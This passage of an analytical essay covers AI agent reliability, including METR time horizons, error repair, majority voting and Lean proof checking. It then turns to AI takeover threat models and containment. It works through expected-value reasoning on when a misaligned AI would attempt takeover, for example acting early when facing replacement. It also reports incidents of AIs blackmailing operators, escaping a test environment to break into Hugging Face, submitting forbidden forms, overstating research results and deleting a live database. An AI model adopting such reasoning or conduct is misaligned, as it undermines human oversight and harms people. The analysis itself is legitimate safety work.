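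Developers can reduce the second kind of failure. In Gray Swan's table, the cheating rates of the two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two, and the worst model's rate is nearly 80 times the best model's, so how a company trains a model seems to matter a great deal. Redwood estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. It thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. Low cheating rates on Gray Swan's scenarios don't contradict this, because the scenarios only cover tasks where Gray Swan can tell whether an agent has cheated.

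The results in *The Hot Mess of AI* can't establish which kind of failure will dominate. The models tested date from the summer of 2025, and the comparisons by size used open-weight models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Trends in total error have often continued from small models to large ones, as Sohl-Dickstein says, but the trend in error incoherence on the hardest questions was noisy even within one model family. Changes in training can also quickly alter how models fail. Redwood found that Opus 4.6 was significantly less prone than Opus 4.5 to leave work unfinished.

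A better test would give current models the same long tasks dozens of times, include some tasks where they could cheat the scoring, and record the direction of each failure and how often it recurred. Gray Swan already repeats its scenarios, so breaking down its results by scenario would show whether a model that cheats once tends to cheat again in the same scenario.

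## Long tasks and computer-checked proofs

People finish long projects even though they make far more than one mistake in a thousand steps, so long tasks don't always require near-perfection. They would if errors couldn't be repaired, because even an agent that rarely errs is likely to fail somewhere in a long series of steps. Designing a chip or running a company takes many thousands of steps, so without repair, an AI would have to be nearly perfect to achieve many of the feats that people expect of a superintelligence.

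### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the AI's success rate. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the AI's working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would.

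The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

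$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

A long task would behave like this if it were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability $p$, we solve for $t$:

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

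METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. By Ord's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 8.7-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. Its chance of failure would be about 2.5% per hour, so on a project of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, it would succeed about once in $10^{22}$ attempts.

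Kinniment and colleagues also found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons at every level of reliability grow at this rate, the 99% horizon will reach 27 hours after about six more doublings, or 22 months. Ord had estimated a lag of about four years, using the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025.

### How well the model fits

Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that 80% horizons were generally four to six times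 shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate makes them only three times shorter. Ord's curve also underestimated human performance on long tasks. The professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Ord changed position in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that lets the failure rate change during a task:

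$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the old formula. When $k$ is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early. The new analysis put $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the change matters most at the extremes:

| | Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | Falling failure rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
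| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Success on a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than either, and Ord notes that it can put the 99% horizon 20 times higher than the falling-rate curve does. Ord therefore calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

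Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work, even with a $k$ of 0.6, because the same shape appears when tasks merely differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing per hour on half of all tasks and a 1% chance on the other half, and these rates never change. It completes 63% of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, an agent with that success rate would complete 39% of twenty-hour tasks and 15% of forty-hour tasks. With the mix of tasks, it completes 47% and 34%, because the easier half raises the average.

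Tasks differ in how reliably a model completes them. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate on a task is constant, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. That corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6, which would mean that the failure rate rises during a task. The same experiments can therefore suggest that agents become either more or less reliable during a task, depending on how the analyst treats differences between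 tasks.

Even the second method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind on two open reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a computer could check each step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A long task may therefore be harder from the start, which is not accounted for in a model where risk accumulates steadily.

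Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also rough, since METR typically had about four attempts at a task and had to use an expert's figure for 29% of the tasks. According to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate is more reliable, because none of ErnestScribbler's variations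 changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

### Repairing mistakes

In Ord's chain of subtasks, any mistake ends the attempt. Real work is more forgiving: a programmer writes a line with a bug in it, sees a test fail, and fixes the line. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step and $c$ the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing $N$ steps is

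$$\big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^{N}.$$

With one error per thousand steps, repairs make an enormous difference:

| Share of errors repaired | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 99% of its errors can take on projects ten times as long as one that repairs 90%, even if it makes just as many errors. So an AI could come to handle far longer projects without becoming much more accurate at each step. Ord suggested in 2025 that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, and that people might be better at it. METR's original paper had already compared failed runs by an older model and a newer one, and reported that the newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the same unsuccessful action.

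However, agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to search for information. An agent can't fix an error it hasn't detected, and a subtle flaw in a research plan is much harder to detect than a failed test. Some actions also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

### Reliability on real research

If a model with a 27-hour horizon were equally good at all kinds of work, it would complete a three-hour task 93% of the time by Ord's first formula, or 83% with a $k$ of 0.6. OpenAI's agents do much worse on the company's own research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for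 inference, the process of running a trained model for its users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two kinds of measurement at 80% reliability and calculated that horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than the horizon measured inside OpenAI. This is a commentator's estimate, and researchers probably don't give their agents a random sample of work. But METR would expect some gap, because its tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people.

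Models have also improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically reward a model for correct answers. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The staff did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office,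 and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Inventing a new method seems harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human-devised training method that they had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results.

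An agent can run every command correctly and still pursue a poor idea or misread its experimental results, so these failures don't look much like a single chance error in a long series of steps. Overstatement is especially damaging because an agent that believes its own inflated report has no reason to look for the error. For such mistakes, $c$ in the formula above falls towards zero.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

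Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Early computers contained thousands of components that sometimes failed, and a long calculation could pass through all of them. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. One of his answers was to do the same job several times and take a majority vote.

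Suppose three voters each err 10% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Nine voters in three groups of three, with a final vote among the groups, would err about 0.2% of the time.

Von Neumann also accounted for errors in the device that counts the votes. If a yes-or-no signal passes through a thousand devices in a row and each flips it 1% of the time, the result is no better than a coin toss. A machine can instead carry many copies of the signal and take majority votes of three at every stage. If the voting devices also err 1% of the time and the errors stay independent, only about 1% of the copies will be wrong at the end, however many stages there are, because the votes remove errors as fast as the devices introduce them. This stops working if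 the voting devices err more than one time in six.

Von Neumann's method can therefore keep the chance of failure from rising with the length of a task, but it needs independent errors. If the three voters always make the same mistakes, their majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single voter. If half of each voter's errors come from a shared cause, voting reduces the error rate only to about 5.8%, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 5%.

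Copies of one AI are likely to share many errors. A hundred copies of KataGo would vote unanimously that a doomed ring was safe. Voting helps most with the errors of a language model that vary from attempt to attempt, which is the part that error incoherence measures. Different models may share fewer errors, but companies train them on similar data, so their errors aren't fully independent either. (The same arithmetic limits what anyone gains from adding more layers of safeguards.)

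### Checking every step

A proof checker is a better second opinion than another copy, because it works in a completely different way from the AI that wrote the proof. Lean, the best-known one for mathematics, is a programming language in which a statement of a theorem is a type, meaning a description of what kind of object would count as its proof. To prove the theorem, someone has to construct an object of that type. Here is a complete proof that if "p and q" is true, so is "q and p":

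```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The assumption `h` is a proof of "p and q". Its first part, `h.1`, proves p, and its second part, `h.2`, proves q. The last line puts the parts together in the opposite order. If the writer had forgotten to swap them, there would have been a proof of p where the theorem requires a proof of q, and Lean would have rejected the entire proof. Longer proofs build on earlier theorems, but a small core program called the kernel still checks every step against a fixed set of rules and rejects any step that breaks them, even if it is plausible or nearly right. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and they can write independent versions to check its results.

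With a checker, an AI that usually fails to find a proof can still be useful. If one attempt in a thousand produces a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, which the checker will identify. Checking also helps when a proof is built in pieces. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, and the AI has a 50% chance of proving each one on any attempt. Its chance of getting them all right in one go is about 1 in $10^{30}$. If it checks each result before moving on and tries again when it fails, it needs about 200 attempts on average. The length of the proof alone then no longer makes success unlikely, though the AI still has to find the right intermediate results, and some problems may be beyond it however often it tries.

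One example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns lists of rules that each link two variables, so that choosing a value for one variable fixes the value of the other. In some lists nearly all the rules can be satisfied together, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of list apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A standard method for dividing a network into two parts, with as many links as possible between them, always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

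On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture and a formal version for Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction completely new. That same month, OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. So an AI can produce a long, original argument with no invalid steps even if it isn't reliable in general.

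The same method can be applied to software, because a theorem can describe a program's behaviour. Engineers have long been able to prove that a program is free of certain faults, but this took a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

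### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but somebody still has to choose the statement. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and asks for a proof that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. An AI that has learned to score well without doing the work might well find the empty-list program before it finds one that sorts.

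True statements can also be narrower than a reader assumes. One of the proofs in Anthropic's project concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of processor designs. It shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and their input stays below a set size. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that the programs compute the right answer. For the Unique Games Conjecture, people had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture mathematicians had discussed since 2002, and that the proof added no convenient assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. Both checks take far less work than checking the proof by hand.

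Many questions have no formal statement to check. Nobody can state in Lean that a research direction is worth a year's work, that a summary of an experiment is fair, or that a plan is what the people paying for it want. In a project that mixes both kinds of work, these judgements soon become the most likely source of error. If an AI has proofs for 10,000 steps but must also make 20 unchecked judgements, and it gets each one right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time.

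## A takeover attempt by an AI that makes mistakes

An AI can't use a proof checker to find out whether a plan to take power will work. The outcome would depend on what people noticed, how quickly they reacted and what other AIs did, so an AI that had proved famous theorems could still misjudge it badly. If it did, people might survive the failed attempt and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against counting on that, because they think humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe.

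### One try

Their 2025 book distinguishes two periods. "Before", no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. "After", a superintelligence would succeed if it tried. The discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* goes through the argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI, or group of AIs, will eventually be able to take over if it tries.
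2. Until then, people can test AIs and survive any failure.
3. These tests can't reproduce the later situation, in which the AI has a real option of taking over.
4. A safety method can therefore pass every test and still fail once an AI has that option.
5. If the method fails, the AI will try to take over.
6. The attempt will succeed, so nobody will get to fix the method and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third premise by imagining a test of whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator. Bob gets mock control of a town, but the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI's mind may also change as it becomes more capable or builds successors.

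| Premise | What it assumes about the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI could take over | It makes fewer costly mistakes than its opponents |
| 2. Earlier tests are survivable | Nothing |
| 3. Tests can't reproduce the real option | It can tell, at least roughly, whether it would win |
| 4. Methods that pass may still fail | Nothing, since the mistakes here are people's |
| 5. The AI will try | Its preferences are coherent enough to sustain a long plan, and power serves them |
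| 6. The attempt will succeed | It is reliable over many actions, or its opponents can't punish its failures |

None of these premises requires an AI that knows everything or works out everything that follows from what it knows. The sixth is also stronger than it needs to be, because relying on an unproven safety method would still be a terrible gamble if a takeover attempt would succeed only 60% of the time. The first premise is an assumption too. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first point, "if there is one", at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

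Yudkowsky had made the argument earlier, in *AGI Ruin*. A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the fourth premise with examples from space flight. In 1982, NASA sent new software to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Another NASA spacecraft, Mars Observer, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into its pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested its equipment on Earth, but it couldn't reproduce 11 months in space.

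Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in a comment on the essay, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before then. Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. He says France learned a lot from the First World War and lost many small engagements without losing the country, but still got only one try at stopping the German invasion of 1940.

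The remaining disagreement is about how much the earlier lessons carry over. A commenter on the "non review" pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Mars Observer, however, failed in space. Such examples show that a change of conditions can be harmless or fatal, but they can't show how likely safety methods are to fail on a superintelligence.

Boaz Barak's objection applies more directly to AIs that make mistakes. He expects companies to deploy a long series of models, each with a little more responsibility than the last. For the danger to stay hidden, every model would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. If a model revealed its intentions in one of every million conversations on average, its chance of hiding them through ten million would be about 1 in 22,000.

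But an AI may not need to hide anything. One commenter replied that it might not think about takeover while it has no chance of winning. Until then, its ordinary mistakes couldn't reveal an intention to take over. Barak's objection works best against an AI that has been plotting all along.

### A plan with twenty steps

To win, an AI needs only to make fewer serious mistakes than the people and AIs opposing it. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could start a chess game without a rook and still beat most people, because a large enough advantage in skill makes up for missing pieces. A rogue AI would start with a much larger handicap, since it would have no army, territory or legal rights.

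Suppose its plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed:

| Chance that a step goes right | Failed steps repaired in time | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | None | 67% |
| 90% | None | 12% |
| 90% | Half | 36% |
| 90% | Four-fifths | 67% |

The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which real steps wouldn't be. A mistake that the AI repairs has the same effect on the result as one that its opponents fail to notice. An AI that errs on one step in ten can therefore do as well as one that errs on one in fifty, if four-fifths of its mistakes are repaired or go unnoticed. Its opponents can lower its odds of success just by paying more attention.

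Yudkowsky's point about space probes also applies to the AI. It would be attempting its first takeover, under conditions it couldn't fully reproduce in advance, and even NASA's very good engineers made mistakes in that position. The AI would have some advantages over NASA, since it could choose its moment, rehearse parts of the plan on a small scale, and prepare several ways to reach the same goal. But rehearsals can attract attention, and a plan that involves building new weapons or factories would need physical experiments.

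The number of attempts matters too. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

That assumes people do nothing in the meantime. If every failure leads them to take precautions that halve the next AI's chance of success, the total chance of a takeover falls to 19%. If the first failure leads them to stop building such systems, it is 10%. But AIs may improve faster than precautions do. If the first attempt has a 10% chance of success and each later one is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the last, the chance of a takeover within five attempts is 81%.

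### Is intelligence enough?

Some people doubt that an AI would ever get close to these odds. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people owe their power mostly to one another. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. On this view, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a whole society.

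Grace adds that other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty, can outweigh intelligence. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People may also refuse to give AIs jobs or legal rights because they can't tell what goals the AIs have. And people will have AI tools of their own, so AIs shouldn't be compared with unaided humans. Grace also says that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply almost word for word to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe everyone out.

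Several of these points depend on the AI being only moderately superhuman. Grace thinks AIs will probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She also grants that the total amount of thinking matters. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Developers can copy an AI as often as their computers allow, so the comparison with one clever person may not hold for long. Corporations differ from AIs because they are made of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

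Another sceptical argument is that an AI may be bad at conquering the world because nobody trains it to do that. All complex programs have bugs and all people have blind spots, and training removes the flaws that hurt an AI at its job but may leave the rest. Isaac Newton devoted years to alchemy, and Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories didn't make him worse at chess. But companies do train AIs in many of the skills a takeover would require, including planning, persuasion, hacking and running large organisations. An AI still wouldn't have practised combining these skills against determined opposition.

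The opposition might also include other AIs. A rogue AI could be much more capable than any human and still lose to a thousand equally capable AIs that are loyal to people. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligences could bargain with one another and divide the gains, leaving humanity out. But he assumes that people don't know how to align any of them. If most of the AIs wanted to protect people, they wouldn't agree to a bargain that left humanity out.

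### When would an AI try?

Whether people see failed attempts depends on how well AIs judge their own chances. Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI, getting caught 0, and waiting 40. If the AI believes it would succeed with probability $p$, trying is worth $100p$, so it tries only when $p$ is above 0.4.

| AI | Actual chance | Believed chance | What it does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
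| Weak and calibrated | 20% | 20% | Waits | 40 |
| Weak and overconfident | 20% | 50% | Tries, and fails four times in five | 20 |
| Strong and calibrated | 60% | 60% | Tries, and fails two times in five | 60 |
| Strong and underconfident | 60% | 30% | Waits | 40 |

An overconfident AI tries too early and usually gives itself away. But even a perfectly calibrated AI would try with a 45% chance of success, and it would fail more often than not, so a failed attempt isn't necessarily a mistake.

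How long an AI waits before attempting a takeover depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. The value of 40 would fit an AI that could later succeed 80% of the time but has only an even chance of surviving to try. If its developers are about to replace it, waiting might be worth only 8, and it should try even with a 10% chance of success. A commenter on the "non review" imagined an AI in this position, acting early because more powerful ones are coming. An AI that is sure to survive and grow stronger has little reason to act before it is almost certain to win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to give no warning, which fits this patient AI best.

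If there are many AIs, the first to attempt a takeover will probably be one that has overestimated its chances. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 20% chance of succeeding, and their estimates of that chance are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Any one AI has only a 2.3% chance of estimating its odds at above 40%. But if their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one makes such an estimate and attempts a takeover. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overvalued the prize.

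This is a reason to expect failures before a success, but it doesn't guarantee them. A hundred copies of the same model might all make the same estimate, which would keep the chance of a premature attempt at 2.3%. An AI that knows about the auction effect could also lower its estimate to compensate, as experienced bidders do.

### Would people heed a failed attempt?

A feeble attempt by an overconfident AI might make people feel safer than they should. In the online text *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe". They don't expect any from a superintelligence, so a warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if an AI helped a terrorist because it hadn't noticed that someone was tricking it, a company might conclude that the AI should have been smarter.

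By August 2025, AIs in laboratory tests had blackmailed their operators to avoid modification and tried to escape the servers they ran on. Yudkowsky and Soares call the response a collective shrug. They think this was partly because the AIs did these things in contrived scenarios and only some of the time. They also note that the damage an AI does doesn't rise in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence.

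They also doubt that AI companies could make good use of a clear warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the next seven crews sent to land on the Moon landed. Nobody can trace an AI's behaviour to its causes in that way, so developers typically retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Even a huge shock may not change policy. COVID drew the world's attention to pandemics, but governments still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

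Other disasters have had the opposite effect. The Chernobyl accident helped to turn several countries against nuclear power, and the September 11 attacks changed airport security around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the attacks as a precedent for a shock that sets off a harsh response to something else. After the attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for it.

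*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out conditions for a useful warning, such as coming early enough for people to react. After considering AI-caused pandemics, military accidents and cyberattacks, it concludes that there may never be a warning that brings an adequate response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to how people use the term "warning shot". Someone who takes it to mean an event that will convince them of the danger can decide that any event that didn't convince them wasn't a warning shot, and keep waiting for one.

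In 2026 the incidents moved from laboratory scenarios to real systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped a supposedly isolated environment. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to get information they needed for their task. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Soares calling the episode a warning shot against making AIs smarter. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit.

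The models that broke into Hugging Face were doing their assigned task by means nobody had approved, not attempting a takeover. But they left the test environment and attacked a real company, which many people would once have considered an obvious warning sign.

The summer's incidents have prompted some action, but far less than a halt. Verma (2026) reports in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down, but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do. Barak had allowed for an outcome like this. He expected many visible failures but accepted that people might explain them away, in which case humanity would have had many shots "and missed them all".

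### Disaster by mistake

A powerful AI could also kill a great many people unintentionally. One argument is that learning a new skill requires failure. People can read everything about riding a bicycle and still fall off. When an AI attempts something nobody has done, it has no record of other people's failures to learn from, so it will have to learn by failing itself. Its experiments could do more damage if it is more powerful.

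On this account, the AI makes mistakes on tasks at the edge of its ability. Taking over the world might be one of these tasks for a while, but it would eventually become easy for a system that kept improving. The AI's errors would then offer little protection from a deliberate attack, and it would move on to harder and more dangerous projects in physics or biology that could go wrong.

One reply is that simulation can replace trial and error. An AI could learn how one kind of molecule behaves, simulate a cell made of millions of them, and make its mistakes in the simulation. This needs less data than it might seem, because identical molecules have the same properties. Existing data may also be enough for many discoveries that nobody has made yet.

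Simulation would prevent many accidents, but probably not all. Some systems would take too much computation to simulate in detail, and chaos limits predictions of others. An AI also can't safely simulate a successor smarter than itself, since running an accurate simulation of such a mind amounts to building it. It would have to get its successor right without a full test, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares say people face with AI. A patient AI could spend a thousand years on the problem, but one with rivals might not have time.

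Another reply is that people make mistakes too, and this has never saved chimpanzees from us. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but humans would still be expected to win a war against chimpanzees. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI's mistakes to protect people from a deliberate attack, but it doesn't address the worry about accidents. People have done chimpanzees enormous harm by clearing forests, without setting out to exterminate them.

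A takeover fails if too many steps go wrong, whereas a single mistake can cause an accident. Suppose an AI that runs laboratories and power grids takes 10,000 risky actions a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 10%. Making fewer mistakes would make this AI safer, but it would make an AI with hostile goals more dangerous.

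Small accidents of this kind already happen. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent that ran into a problem with its login details at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Trying to fix the problem, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database.

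### A longer list of threats

If an AI with bad goals never made mistakes, the only threat worth discussing would be a successful takeover. An AI that makes mistakes poses other threats too. A failed takeover attempt could still kill millions of people before anyone stopped it. An AI that doesn't want power could cause a disaster while doing its job. And someone could exploit an AI's weaknesses to turn it against its owners or the public.

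*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power a superintelligence would confer, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI goes rogue. An exploitable AI would give that power to people who could never have built one. An attack may be easy to reuse even if it was hard to discover, as with the ring trick in Go. If a company runs a million copies of one AI, a trick that makes one copy drop its safeguards may work on all of them.

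The attacker could be another AI. It would start with the same handicap as every rogue AI, but each system it hijacked would give it more money, access and computing power.

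## Containing an AI that makes mistakes

Containment means limiting what an AI can reach or do, and being able to stop it. A company might run an AI on computers with no internet connection, have software check its actions, or keep a working off switch. Any of these can fail, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue from a theorem about computer programs that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible. (A journal published the final version in 2021.)

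### A guard that is never wrong

The guard in the argument reads a program and its input, determines whether running the program would harm people, and blocks it if so. Otherwise, it lets the program run. The proof that no such guard can exist starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

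Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect guard would solve the halting problem. Take any program and any input, and build this one around them:

```python
def halt_then_harm(program, data):
    run(program, data)    # may never finish
    harm_someone()        # happens only if the line above finishes
```

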